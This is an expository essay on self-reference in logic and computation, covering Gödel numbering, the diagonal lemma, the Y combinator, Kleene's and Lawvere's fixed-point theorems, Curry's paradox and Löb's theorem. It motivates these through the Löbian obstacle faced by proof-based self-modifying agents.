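# Self-Reference and Self-Trust in Self-Modifying Agents: Fixed Points, the Diagonal Lemma and the Löbian Obstacle

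## Formal theories, provability and agents that act on proofs

A self-modifying agent is a program that can change its own code, or write another program and hand over control to it. Researchers in logic and AI study a strict version that makes a change only if it can first prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the new program is safe. In the most direct set-up, such an agent cannot approve a replacement that reasons as well as it does, because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about what a set of axioms can prove about its own proofs. Much of the later research is a search for set-ups in which approval is possible.

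Programs that require a proof before a change already exist. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes one that guards an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. A user may propose a new rule for how the interpreter applies a function to its arguments, but must supply a proof that the change is a conservative extension, meaning that everything that already worked still gives the same result. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One accepted change gives a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, by multiplication, while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The system refuses a change that would double every numerical result, because no proof of conservative extension exists for it.

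A rule for multiplying numbers does no reasoning, so its safety depends only on what it computes. A program has more difficulty approving a replacement that will choose its later actions by searching for proofs, because it has to evaluate those proofs before they are written.

### Theories, proofs and code numbers

A formal theory T consists of axioms and rules of inference. A program must be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule (Panu Raatikainen, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A proof in T is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier entries by a rule. Modus ponens, for instance, permits adding ψ once φ and φ → ψ are on the list. The notation T ⊢ φ means that φ has a proof in T.

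The usual example of T is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers. Its language has 0, addition, multiplication and a successor symbol ′, so 0′ stands for 1 and 0″ for 2. PA has a few axioms about these symbols, together with the principle of induction, that if a property holds of 0, and holds of x′ whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. For example, PA proves 0 + x = x by induction, using the axioms x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. The first axiom gives 0 + 0 = 0, and if 0 + x = x, then the second gives 0 + x′ = (0 + x)′ = x′.

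PA's sentences are all about numbers, so to state anything about proofs in PA, one has to encode the proofs as numbers. Kurt Gödel found a way to do this. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, the symbol 0 gets the number 1, the successor symbol gets 2 and the equals sign gets 5. A string of symbols becomes a product of successive primes with those numbers as exponents. The formula 0 = 0 gives the sequence 1, 5, 1, so its code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Decoding works because every number factors into primes in only one way. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and so the expression 0′. A proof is a list of formulas, and the same method turns the list into one very large number. The code of a formula φ is written ⌜φ⌝.

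Checking a proof is now a calculation. An arithmetical formula Prf(p, x) holds exactly when p codes a proof in T of the formula with code x, and T can prove or refute it for any two particular numbers. The sentence □φ (read "box φ") abbreviates ∃p Prf(p, ⌜φ⌝), meaning that φ is provable in T. A subscript, as in □_S φ, names a theory other than T.

T ⊢ φ and T ⊢ □φ are easily confused. If φ is 0 = 0, then T ⊢ φ is a claim made from outside T, that T proves a fact about zero. □φ is a sentence of arithmetic stating that some number codes a proof of φ in T, and T ⊢ □φ means that T proves this sentence. If φ has a proof, T can prove □φ. If φ has no proof, T can prove of any particular number that it does not code one, but it cannot in general prove that no number does.

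### The derivability conditions

Nearly every argument about □ depends on three facts that Martin Löb isolated in the paper containing his theorem. Rineke Verbrugge lists them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. The names used here are common ones.

- Necessitation: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- Distribution: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- Internal necessitation: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

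Necessitation holds because proofs are finite. If T proves φ, then some number n codes a proof of φ, and a finite calculation verifies this. T proves the result of every such calculation, so it proves Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝) and therefore ∃p Prf(p, ⌜φ⌝).

For distribution, a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ when ψ is added at the end by modus ponens. This is a simple operation on the code numbers, and T can prove that it always works.

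Internal necessitation is the argument for necessitation carried out inside T. That argument takes an arbitrary proof p and constructs a second proof, which certifies that p is correct. It uses only finite lists and calculations, so it can be coded into arithmetic, and PA has enough induction to prove it for all p at once. Necessitation applies only when T has a proof of φ, but internal necessitation is an implication that T proves for every φ, including sentences such as 0 = 0′ that have no proof if T is consistent.

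According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, checking in full detail that a given formula meets these conditions is long and tedious. Computers now do some of this work. Reservoir's *Foundation*, a library of mathematical logic for Lean, includes machine-checked proofs of both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and the standard proof of the second uses these conditions.

The three conditions also appear outside arithmetic. If □φ means "the agent knows φ", distribution assumes that an agent knows the consequences of what it knows, and internal necessitation assumes that when it knows something, it knows that it knows it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds all three conditions in the standard logics of knowledge and belief that game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents. It shows that these logics become inconsistent if they allow self-referential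 sentences.

The conditions do not include the principle □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, φ is true". All instances of this principle together form the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only if T proves φ.

### Consistent, sound, and the numbers nobody meant

The omission looks odd at first, since anyone who uses PA believes its theorems are true. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary natural numbers. Soundness implies consistency, because a contradiction is never true. The converse fails, as the standard example shows.

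Let ⊥ stand for the false sentence 0 = 0′. Then ¬□⊥ expresses that T is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory of PA's strength cannot prove this sentence about itself. It follows that if PA is consistent, it remains so when □⊥ is added as an axiom, where □ still means provability in plain PA. If the addition led to a contradiction, PA would prove ¬□⊥, and so its own consistency, which the theorem rules out. But the new axiom is false, because it asserts that PA has a proof of 0 = 0′, and there isn't one. The enlarged theory also proves of each particular number, 0, 1, 2 and so on, that it does not code such a proof, while proving that some number does.

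Logicians explain this with models. A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms hold, and every consistent theory has one. The intended model of PA, called the standard model, is the ordinary numbers. In a model of PA plus □⊥, some element must satisfy the formula Prf(x, ⌜⊥⌝), and no ordinary number does. Such a model must therefore contain extra elements that come after all the ordinary numbers, and one of these satisfies the formula. But that element doesn't encode a finite list of formulas, so the sentence "a proof of ⊥ exists" holds in this nonstandard model even though there is no real proof. Raatikainen makes the same point with Gödel's original unprovable sentence, and adds that no theory of this kind can exclude the unintended models.

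PA cannot prove □⊥ → ⊥, because a theorem of PA must hold in every model of PA, and the nonstandard model just described makes □⊥ true and ⊥ false. From outside a theory T, however, we can reason that if T is sound and T ⊢ □φ, then □φ is true of the ordinary numbers, so a genuine proof of φ exists and T ⊢ φ. This inference needs only 1-consistency, which means that T proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number with such-and-such a checkable property". The step from □φ to φ is therefore safe for anyone entitled to assume that T is 1-consistent, but an agent that reasons only in T does not have this assumption among its axioms.

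### The proof-based agent and its successor

A proof-based agent is a program that takes an action only after finding a proof in its theory that the action meets a fixed criterion. *A simple model of the Loebstacle* gives an example in a few lines of pseudocode. The agent has three possible actions, continue, quit and explode, and a finite list of utilities, which are numbers that measure how good an outcome is. It goes through the pairs of an action and a utility, highest utility first, searching PA for a proof that the action yields at least that utility, and takes the first action for which it finds one. If every search fails, it takes a default action, which the designer has to justify separately because the agent has no proof for it. To run on a real machine, the agent also needs a limit on proof length, since a search for a proof that does not exist would otherwise never end.

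The criterion can use a goal instead of utilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) is the starting point for most of this literature. Its agent has a goal G and takes an action only if there is a proof that the action brings about G. Hibbard (2014) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that such an agent does not maximise utility, because it accepts any action with such a proof.

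One available action may be to build a successor, another program that acts afterwards. In Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a machine M₁ will not activate a second machine M₂ unless it can trust M₂ to achieve G, and M₂ may face the same choice about a third machine. Self-modification is the special case in which the successor replaces its builder. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for research on the problem, notes that the predecessor and the successor are usually one agent at different times. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) calls the kind of test that such an agent applies to a rewrite of itself a "proof-carrying gate". The gate verifies a relation between the old agent and the proposed change, so the same new code could be acceptable as a successor to one program but not to another.

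If the successor is also proof-based, the builder can tell from its code that every action it takes will have a proof of safety. That is a statement of the form □φ, but the builder's criterion requires φ.

### Why anyone studies so idealised an agent

No AI system in use decides everything by formal proof, and the people who work on this model do not expect one to. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares acknowledge this in *Vingean Reflection*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the work took place. Their case for the model starts from what they call the Vingean principle: an agent that could predict in detail what a smarter successor will do would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to reason abstractly, by showing that whatever the successor does will have some property. Expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a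 rational agent, does not reflect this restriction. Formal proof does, because an agent can aim to prove "every action this program takes will satisfy C" without being able to list the actions. Fallenstein and Soares call proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available, and hope that lessons from it will carry over to more realistic agents.

Patrick LaVictoire gives a plainer reason in MIRI's *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (2015). Löb's theorem illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world, and a formal setting allows clean proofs about this self-reference. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff are similarly modest about the engineering implications and do not claim that the difficulty will block AI.

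Hibbard is less convinced that proof offers much, because an agent whose goal concerns the outside world has to assume prior probabilities about its observations and even about the reliability of its own memory. Those assumptions are arbitrary, he argues, so the agent's proofs about the world are no more reliable than another agent's statistical estimates. This seems right, and it is a strong objection to the hope that a proof-based agent would be certain to behave well. It is a weaker objection to using the model to study self-trust, because the gap between □φ and φ exists even when φ is a sentence of pure arithmetic, and no choice of prior probabilities for the outside world would close it.

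## How sentences and programs refer to themselves

To prove anything about a rewrite of itself, an agent needs an expression that stands for its own code. But a formula can't contain the numeral for its own code. The numeral for n has n successor symbols, so in the prime-number coding described above, any formula containing it has a code of at least 2ⁿ, which is larger than n. Likewise, a program can't contain a complete quotation of itself, because it would have to be longer than it is. Logicians and programmers both get around this by writing an expression with a gap in it, then filling the gap with that expression or a quotation of it.

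### The Y combinator

The trick is easiest to follow in the lambda calculus, a small language in which every expression is a function. The expression λx.M is the function that takes x and returns M, and f x means f applied to x. The only rule of calculation, called reduction, turns (λx.M) N into M with N in place of x. Functions have no names, so a function cannot call itself by name. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lambda Calculi* includes among its first examples a term that makes up for this, the Y combinator:

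Y = λf.(λx.f(x x))(λx.f(x x))

Applied to any function g, it reduces as follows.

```
Y g  →  (λx.g(x x)) (λx.g(x x))         put g for f
     →  g( (λx.g(x x)) (λx.g(x x)) )    put the second half for x in the first
```

If W stands for λx.g(x x), the first line is W W and the second is g(W W). So W W is a fixed point of g, meaning that g(W W) computes the same thing as W W.

Recursion is the usual application. The factorial of n is n × (n − 1) × … × 1, and the natural definition mentions factorial again on its right-hand side. To avoid this, let F be a function that does one step and takes as its argument f whatever will do the rest:

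F = λf.λn. if n = 0 then 1 else n × f(n − 1)

With W = λx.F(x x), the calculation of 3 factorial runs:

```
Y F 3  →  (W W) 3
       →  F (W W) 3
       →  3 × (W W) 2
       →  3 × F (W W) 2
       →  3 × 2 × (W W) 1
       →  3 × 2 × 1 × (W W) 0
       →  3 × 2 × 1 × 1  =  6
```

Each time the calculation needs another step, W W produces a new copy of F. At 0 the conditional returns 1 without using f, and the copying stops. This works only if the language doesn't evaluate W W until its value is needed. Python evaluates arguments before calling a function, so W W expands until the program runs out of memory. The standard fix is to replace x x with λv.x x v, which delays the self-application until the function is called on a number.

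Y supplies a fixed point for every function in the lambda calculus, but that fixed point may be a calculation that never finishes. For example, no number equals itself plus one, yet Y(λn.n + 1) is a valid expression. It reduces to (W W) + 1, then (W W) + 1 + 1, and so on, without ever reaching a number.

### The diagonal lemma

A formula of arithmetic can take a formula's code as its argument, including its own code, though it cannot take the formula itself. This is enough for the diagonal lemma: for any formula φ(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence ψ such that T ⊢ ψ ↔ φ(⌜ψ⌝).

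The proof needs a function, diag, that applies a formula to its own code. If n is the code of a formula A(x), then diag(n) is the code of the sentence A(⌜A⌝), formed by replacing x with the numeral for n. For example, diag takes the code of "x = 0" to the code of the false sentence "⌜x = 0⌝ = 0". The substitution is mechanical, so T can calculate diag for any particular number.

1. Let β(x) be the formula φ(diag(x)).
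2. Let ψ be the sentence β(⌜β⌝). Written out, ψ is φ(diag(⌜β⌝)).
3. By the definition of diag, diag(⌜β⌝) is the code of β(⌜β⌝), which is ψ. T proves the equation diag(⌜β⌝) = ⌜ψ⌝ by calculation.
4. Replacing diag(⌜β⌝) by its value in step 2 gives T ⊢ ψ ↔ φ(⌜ψ⌝).

ψ contains the numeral for β's code and a recipe for getting from there to its own, so the size problem never comes up. One detail needs tidying, because PA has no symbol for diag. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* handles this with a formula that expresses substitution. In the notation used here, β(x) becomes ∃y[D(x, y) ∧ φ(y)], where D(x, y) expresses that y = diag(x), and T proves that ⌜ψ⌝ is the only y for which D(⌜β⌝, y) holds.

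Here are the two constructions side by side.

| Y combinator | Diagonal lemma |
|---|---|
| a function g | a formula φ(x) |
| x x, which is x applied to x | diag(x), the code of formula x applied to its own code |
| W = λx.g(x x) | β(x) = φ(diag(x)) |
| W W | ψ = β(⌜β⌝) |
| W W reduces to g(W W) | T calculates that diag(⌜β⌝) = ⌜ψ⌝ |
| W W computes the same as g(W W) | T ⊢ ψ ↔ φ(⌜ψ⌝) |

The diagonal lemma replaces "x applied to x" with "a formula applied to its own quotation". English phrases can also be applied to their own quotations. *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox* derives the lemma from a puzzle about adjectives that do not describe themselves, such as "long", by formalising how an expression's name is put into the expression itself.

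Most sentences the lemma produces are uninteresting. In the prime coding, every code is even because the first symbol contributes at least one factor of 2. If φ(x) is "x is even", then ψ is equivalent to the claim that its own code is even, and T proves ψ by arithmetic. If φ(x) is "x is odd", T refutes ψ in the same way. Gödel chose "x is the code of an unprovable formula", which gives a sentence G with T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If T is consistent, it cannot prove G.

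An example due to Rohit Parikh bears more closely on agents with limited computing time. Yanofsky presents it in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* as another application of the lemma. For a large number n, take a sentence C equivalent to "C has no proof shorter than n symbols". If T is consistent, C has no such proof, since T would also prove that this short proof exists, and so refute C. But T can also prove that C is provable. If C had no proof at all, it would have no short one, so it would be true, and a search through the finitely many short candidates would confirm it and amount to a proof. Hence C has a proof, and this argument stays fairly short even when n is enormous. An agent with a limit on proof length could therefore prove □C but never be able to write out a proof of C, even though C is true and provable in the agent's theory.

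### Programs that have their own source code

The same construction works on programs. We number all programs and write {n} for the function that program n computes. By Kleene's recursion theorem (1938), for any computable rule h that turns each program into a program, some program e computes the same function as h(e), so {e} = {h(e)}.

To find e, let s(m) be the program that runs program m on its own number m, applies h to the result, and runs the resulting program. So {s(m)} = {h({m}(m))}. Writing down s(m) is a mechanical task, so there is a program t with {t}(m) = s(m) for every m. Take e = s(t), which is what t returns when given its own number. Then {e} = {s(t)} = {h({t}(t))} = {h(s(t))} = {h(e)}. The expression {m}(m) corresponds to x x.

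One consequence of the theorem for self-modification is that any rule for rewriting programs leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged. That program need not be interesting, and it may never halt.

A second form of the theorem is closer to what an agent needs. For any program q with two inputs, some program e satisfies {e}(y) = q(e, y) for every y. (Such an e is a fixed point of h, where h(p) is the program that runs q with p as its first input.) A programmer can therefore write any program as though it had a variable holding its own complete source code. *The Y Combinator (aka, diagonalization)* introduces Y through the same problem of writing a program that refers to its own source code.

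If q simply returns its first input, the result is a quine, a program that prints itself. *Löb’s Theorem*, a 2016 paper subtitled *A functional pearl of dependently typed quining*, gives a two-line example in Python. With its variable renamed, it is:

```
s = 's = %s\nprint(s %% repr(s))'
print(s % repr(s))
```

The string s is a template for the whole program, with %s marking where the template itself should go. The function repr puts quotation marks around a string, and the % operator replaces %s with a given string. The second line therefore inserts the template's own quotation into the template, which is diag in another notation.

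A few more lines make a toy agent that has both its own source and that of a successor:

```
k = 1
s = 'k = %s\ns = %s\nme = s %% (k, repr(s))\nnew = s %% (k + 1, repr(s))\npolicy = lambda offer: offer >= k\nif approve(me, new): run(new)'
me = s % (k, repr(s))
new = s % (k + 1, repr(s))
policy = lambda offer: offer >= k
if approve(me, new): run(new)
```

This agent accepts any offer worth at least `k`. The variable `me` holds its source code, and `new` holds the source code of a successor that is identical except that `k` is 2 instead of 1. The function `run` starts a program, and `approve` searches for a proof that the second program meets a criterion set by the first. Since both programs' texts have code numbers, claims about either policy can be written as sentences of arithmetic. Suppose the criterion is that the successor accept nothing the agent would refuse. This is easy to prove for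 the policy line, because an offer worth at least 2 is also worth at least 1. The last line of `new` is harder to judge, because what it starts depends on proofs nobody has written yet.

A program can have its own source code without being able to find out what that code does. Suppose a program obtains its own source, runs it, and returns 1 if the answer is 0 and 0 otherwise. This produces no contradiction, because the program starts a copy of itself, which starts another copy, and none of them ever returns an answer.

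A similar program shows that no test can sort all successors correctly. Suppose that some programs behave safely and some do not, and that a procedure could decide which for every program. Then a program could submit its own source to the procedure, imitate an unsafe program if the verdict is "safe", and imitate a safe one otherwise, so either verdict would be wrong. Yanofsky uses this argument to derive the general result, Rice's theorem, that no procedure can decide a property of what programs compute unless all programs have it or none do. A proof-based agent avoids the conflict because its test may reject safe programs for which it finds no proof.

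### Lawvere's theorem

In 1969 William Lawvere identified the argument that these constructions share. His version uses category theory, and Yanofsky restates it with sets and functions. Let N be a set of descriptions and V a set of values, and let val(a, b) be the value that description b gives when applied to a. A description b represents a function g from N to V if g(a) = val(a, b) for every a in N.

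Lawvere's theorem states that if every function from N to V has a description in N, then every function α from V to V has a fixed point. To prove it, let val(t, a) be the value at a of the function that t describes, and let g(a) = α(val(a, a)). Some t in N describes g, so val(t, a) = α(val(a, a)) for every a. Setting a = t gives val(t, t) = α(val(t, t)), so val(t, t) is a fixed point of α.

For the Y combinator, descriptions and values are both lambda terms, val(a, b) is b a, and t is W. For the diagonal lemma, descriptions are formulas with one free variable, values are sentences, and val(a, b) is b(⌜a⌝). The map α turns a sentence P into φ(⌜P⌝), and t is β. For Kleene's theorem, descriptions are programs, and α corresponds to the rewriting rule h.

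The theorem's contrapositive gives impossibility results. Negation on the two truth values has no fixed point, so no system of descriptions can represent every true-or-false property of its own descriptions. Cantor's theorem that a set always has more subsets than members is one instance. Russell's paradox, Turing's halting problem and Tarski's theorem on truth have the same form.

The hypothesis is very strong. With ordinary sets it fails whenever V has two or more members, because some function on V then sends every member to a different member. Lawvere's setting avoids this by counting only functions that preserve a given structure, and nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* states the condition using a "point-surjective" map, roughly one that reaches every function of the permitted kind. Yanofsky also points out that the proof needs a description only of the function g, which is much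 less than the hypothesis assumes.

A formal agent needs three modest abilities to refer to itself. Its expressions must have names that other expressions can take as input, and it must be able to use the same name twice, as in val(a, a), and apply α to the result. PA and any ordinary programming language have all three abilities. Haim Gaifman, in *Naming and diagonalization, from Cantor to Gödel to Kleene*, traces self-reference to the first, the possibility of naming functions by members of the domain they act on. *Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories* (2026) generalises the diagonal lemma to categories with codes, and its definition of a code structure is designed to be just sufficient for the proof.

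Yanofsky's treatment of the diagonal lemma has a gap. It counts two sentences as the same value if T proves them equivalent, but α depends on a sentence's code, and equivalent sentences can have different codes. If φ(x) is "x codes a formula with exactly three symbols", then φ holds for the code of 0 = 0 but not for the code of 0 + 0 = 0, although T proves both sentences. The gap can be closed by keeping the sentences distinct and requiring only that T prove val(a, t) ↔ α(val(a, a)). The four-step proof above already does this, so the lemma still holds.

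### What quotation changes

In the lambda calculus, g receives the expression W W itself, while in arithmetic φ receives only a numeral. Curry's paradox, which Haskell Curry published in 1942, shows what can happen without the numeral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* (2017) introduces it with a friend who claims that if this very claim is true, time is infinite. Let κ be a sentence interchangeable with κ → π, where π is any claim.

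1. Assume κ.
2. Since κ is interchangeable with κ → π, we also have κ → π.
3. Lines 1 and 2 give π by modus ponens. We reached π by assuming κ, so κ → π holds without the assumption.
4. Since κ → π is interchangeable with κ, we have κ.
5. Lines 3 and 4 give π.

The argument does not use negation, and π could be a false sentence such as "all numbers are prime". Besides the interchange, it uses modus ponens and the right to use an assumption twice. A language that has both Y and an implication sign can express κ directly as Y(λp.(p → π)). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry on Curry's Paradox*, Curry directed the argument at the untyped lambda calculus and his own combinatory logic, which were both used as systems of logic at the time. He wanted to keep the self-applying terms, and held that an expression such as κ is meaningful but does not denote a proposition, so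 the rules for propositions do not apply to it.

Typed programming languages make the connection between the paradox and the endless loop exact. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a type is a proposition and a program of that type is a proof of it, so a program of type A → B turns proofs of A into proofs of B. A Y combinator for such a language would have type (A → A) → A for every A. The identity function λx.x has type A → A, so Y(λx.x) would have type A, and every proposition, even a false one, would have a proof. When run, Y(λx.x) reduces to itself forever.

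For the expression x x to have type A, x must be a function that takes an argument of its own type and returns something of type A. Its type R must therefore equal R → A, which is a Curry sentence. With such an R, λx.x x has type R → A, and therefore also type R, so applying it to itself gives something of type A, as in lines 3 to 5. Proof languages avoid this by rejecting x x and by accepting a recursive program as a proof only if it is sure to terminate.

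Arithmetic needs no such ban, because there the lemma yields only ψ ↔ φ(⌜ψ⌝). To rebuild Curry's sentence, φ(x) would have to mean "if the sentence with code x is true, then π". Yanofsky does this derivation with a symbol that turns a code back into its sentence. He leaves the resulting paradox open and suggests that the lemma may need a restriction on φ. Tarski's theorem provides one. Suppose T had a formula True(x) and proved True(⌜ψ⌝) ↔ ψ for every sentence ψ. Applying the diagonal lemma to ¬True(x) would give a ψ that T proves equivalent to ¬True(⌜ψ⌝), and so to its own negation. Therefore a consistent T has no such formula True(x), and so it doesn't have the φ required for the paradox.

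T does have a formula for provability. Using it in place of truth gives a sentence ψ equivalent to □ψ → π, the sentence at the centre of Löb's theorem. Curry's argument now fails at line 3. Assuming ψ gives □ψ → π, but modus ponens then requires □ψ, and assuming ψ does not show that ψ is provable. *Löb’s Theorem* shows the same difference with two imagined Python functions. One builds the type for "if this sentence is provable, then X" from a quoted copy of its own text, and it returns an answer. The other must evaluate its quoted text to build the type for "if this sentence is true, then X", and it never halts.

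The diagonal lemma adds no axiom to T. The sentence ψ is already in the language, and the equivalence is a theorem of T, so an agent whose theory is consistent can use any number of self-referential sentences without risk of contradiction.

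## Löb's theorem and its proof

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to the claim that G is unprovable. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H with T ⊢ H ↔ □H. The equivalence alone doesn't seem to settle whether T proves H. If T proves H, then H is true, and if T doesn't, H is false, and neither outcome looks contradictory. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that T always proves H. An earlier version of Löb's note dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and the journal's referee suggested the general result:

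If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Henkin's question is a special case, because H ↔ □H includes □H → H.

For example, let φ be Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. PA can prove that if PA proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true, only if PA proves the conjecture itself. This is surprising because all of PA's theorems are true, so the implication is true whether or not PA proves the conjecture. Once T proves φ, the implication □φ → φ is trivial, because φ follows from any premise. The instances of the soundness schema that T can prove are therefore exactly those for which it already proves φ, which makes them useless.

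### The proof

Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* motivates the proof with a sentence S: "If S is provable, then I am Santa Claus." Suppose S is provable. Then it is also provable that S is provable, and modus ponens combines the two proofs into a proof that I am Santa Claus. If whatever is provable is true, then I am Santa Claus. We have therefore shown that if S is provable, then I am Santa Claus, which is S itself. Since we have proved S, S is provable, so I am Santa Claus.

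The formal proof replaces "I am Santa Claus" with φ and S with the Löb sentence L, which comes from applying the diagonal lemma to "if x codes a provable formula, then φ". The hypothesis is T ⊢ □φ → φ. T then proves each of these lines:

1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), by necessitation from the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), by distribution from line 2.
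4. □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ), by distribution.
5. □L → □□L, by internal necessitation.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 3, 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ, from line 6 and the hypothesis.
8. L, from line 7 and the right-to-left half of line 1.
9. □L, by necessitation from line 8.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The first six lines don't use the hypothesis, so T proves □L → □φ even when φ is false. The proof uses the hypothesis only to get from □φ to φ.

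The theorem holds for any □ that meets the same conditions, which explains why the logics of knowledge in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* become inconsistent when they allow self-reference. Such logics usually have □φ → φ as an axiom for every φ, because nobody can know something false. If they also have a Löb sentence for each φ, the ten lines of the proof can be used to prove every φ.

The derivation is short because most of the work is in proving the three conditions. Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025), in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, looked for a less tedious approach. They assumed a form of Church's thesis, the principle that every function is computable in a fixed model of computation. This immediately gives a formula Pr(x) such that PA proves φ exactly when it proves Pr(⌜φ⌝). The formula is enough to prove Gödel's first incompleteness theorem but not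 Löb's theorem, which also requires PA to prove general facts about Pr, as in lines 4 and 5.

Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, describe how the Lean library *Foundation* constructs the usual formula and verifies all three conditions within arithmetic. Writing out the derivations would have meant using Lean to formalize proofs in one formal system about proofs in another. They mostly avoided this by showing that the required statements hold in every model of a weak fragment of PA and then applying the completeness theorem, which guarantees that a theory proves whatever holds in all its models.

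### The second incompleteness theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is the contradiction ⊥. The hypothesis is then that T proves □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that T is consistent. So if T proves its own consistency, T proves ⊥.

The result depends on which formula □ abbreviates. J. Barkley Rosser's version counts a proof of φ only if no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code. If T is consistent, no theorem has a refutation, so this version picks out the same theorems as before. But T can prove that ⊥ is not provable in Rosser's sense, as Saitou and Noguchi also verify. A proof of ¬⊥ has some particular code n, and T can check that no number below n codes a proof of ⊥. Any proof of ⊥ would therefore have a larger code than n and would not count. If Rosser's formula satisfied both distribution and internal necessitation, Löb's theorem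 would prevent a consistent T from proving that ⊥ is unprovable in this sense, so the formula must fail at least one of those conditions.

Redefining "provable" in some such way cannot give a consistent theory T the whole soundness schema if the new predicate satisfies necessitation. Let R(x) be any formula for which necessitation holds. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D that T proves equivalent to ¬R(⌜D⌝). If T proved R(⌜D⌝) → D, it would prove D, because ¬R(⌜D⌝) also implies D. By necessitation, T would then also prove R(⌜D⌝), which is equivalent to ¬D. A consistent T therefore cannot prove the schema's instance for D.

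### Particular proofs and proofs in general

Every unprovable φ has a model similar to the nonstandard model in which □⊥ is true. If T does not prove φ, then T + ¬φ, the theory T with ¬φ as an extra axiom, is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, T + ¬φ can't prove its own consistency, so it remains consistent if we add the claim that T + ¬φ is inconsistent. The resulting theory therefore has a model. T can prove that T + ¬φ is inconsistent exactly when T proves φ, so □φ is true in this model. But φ is false there, because ¬φ is an axiom. The model satisfies every axiom of T but not □φ → φ, so T does not prove □φ → φ.

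This is a second proof of Löb's theorem, provided that we can prove the incompleteness theorem without Löb's theorem, as Gödel did. It applies even when φ is true. As before, the element that satisfies Prf(x, ⌜φ⌝) in the model is one of the extra elements and not a real proof.

T has no such difficulty with a particular proof. For every ordinary number n,

T ⊢ Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝) → φ.

If n codes a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and so proves Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝) → φ. If n does not, T refutes Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝) by calculation, and the implication again follows. *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) calls this explicit reflection. An agent that receives a finished proof can check it and act on the conclusion, but to approve a successor in advance it needs □φ → φ, which covers all possible proofs in one sentence. T has a separate proof of the implication for each n, but in general these proofs don't combine into one, and none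 of them applies to the extra elements of a nonstandard model.

Work on "selector proofs" comes close to the general statement. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) describes a computable function that takes any derivation D in PA and returns a PA-proof that D is not a proof of ⊥. Each derivation uses only finitely many axioms, and for every n, PA proves that its first n axioms are consistent. The function finds an n large enough to cover the axioms in D and builds its proof from the consistency of those n axioms. PA can also verify that the function works for every D, so it proves ∀x □¬Prf(x, ⌜⊥⌝).

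*Provability of Consistency* (2026) cites David Hilbert's guidelines for consistency proofs as a precedent for this, since they called for a method that works on any given derivation. But PA still doesn't prove ¬□⊥, and selector proofs give PA no new theorems. The verified statement is that, for each x, a certain fact about x is provable. To derive its own consistency from this, PA would have to remove the □ for all x at once.

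The verification is also weaker evidence than it looks, because PA can verify a much simpler function. If D is not a proof of ⊥, this function returns the calculation showing so. If D is a proof of ⊥, the function extends it to a proof of "D is not a proof of ⊥", since anything follows from a contradiction. The more elaborate function is interesting because it does not depend on this trick. Selector proofs of either kind also have a limit. According to *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025), T has no selector proof of consistency for any theory that contains T + ¬□⊥.

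### Provability logic

After line 1, the proof of Löb's theorem treats L and φ as units and uses only □ and the ordinary connectives. The modal logic GL, which takes its name from Gödel and Löb, isolates this kind of reasoning. Its formulas combine letters p, q and so on with ⊥, the connectives and □. It has modus ponens and necessitation as rules, and its axioms are the propositional tautologies, distribution, and

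□(□A → A) → □A.

This last axiom is Löb's theorem stated inside T, and Löb showed that PA proves it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its modal form first appeared in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not discuss arithmetic.

GL doesn't need internal necessitation (□A → □□A) as an axiom. Let B be A ∧ □A. Since □B implies □A, we have A → (□B → B). Necessitation and distribution turn this into □A → □(□B → B), and the Löb axiom then gives □A → □B. Since □B also implies □□A, we get □A → □□A.

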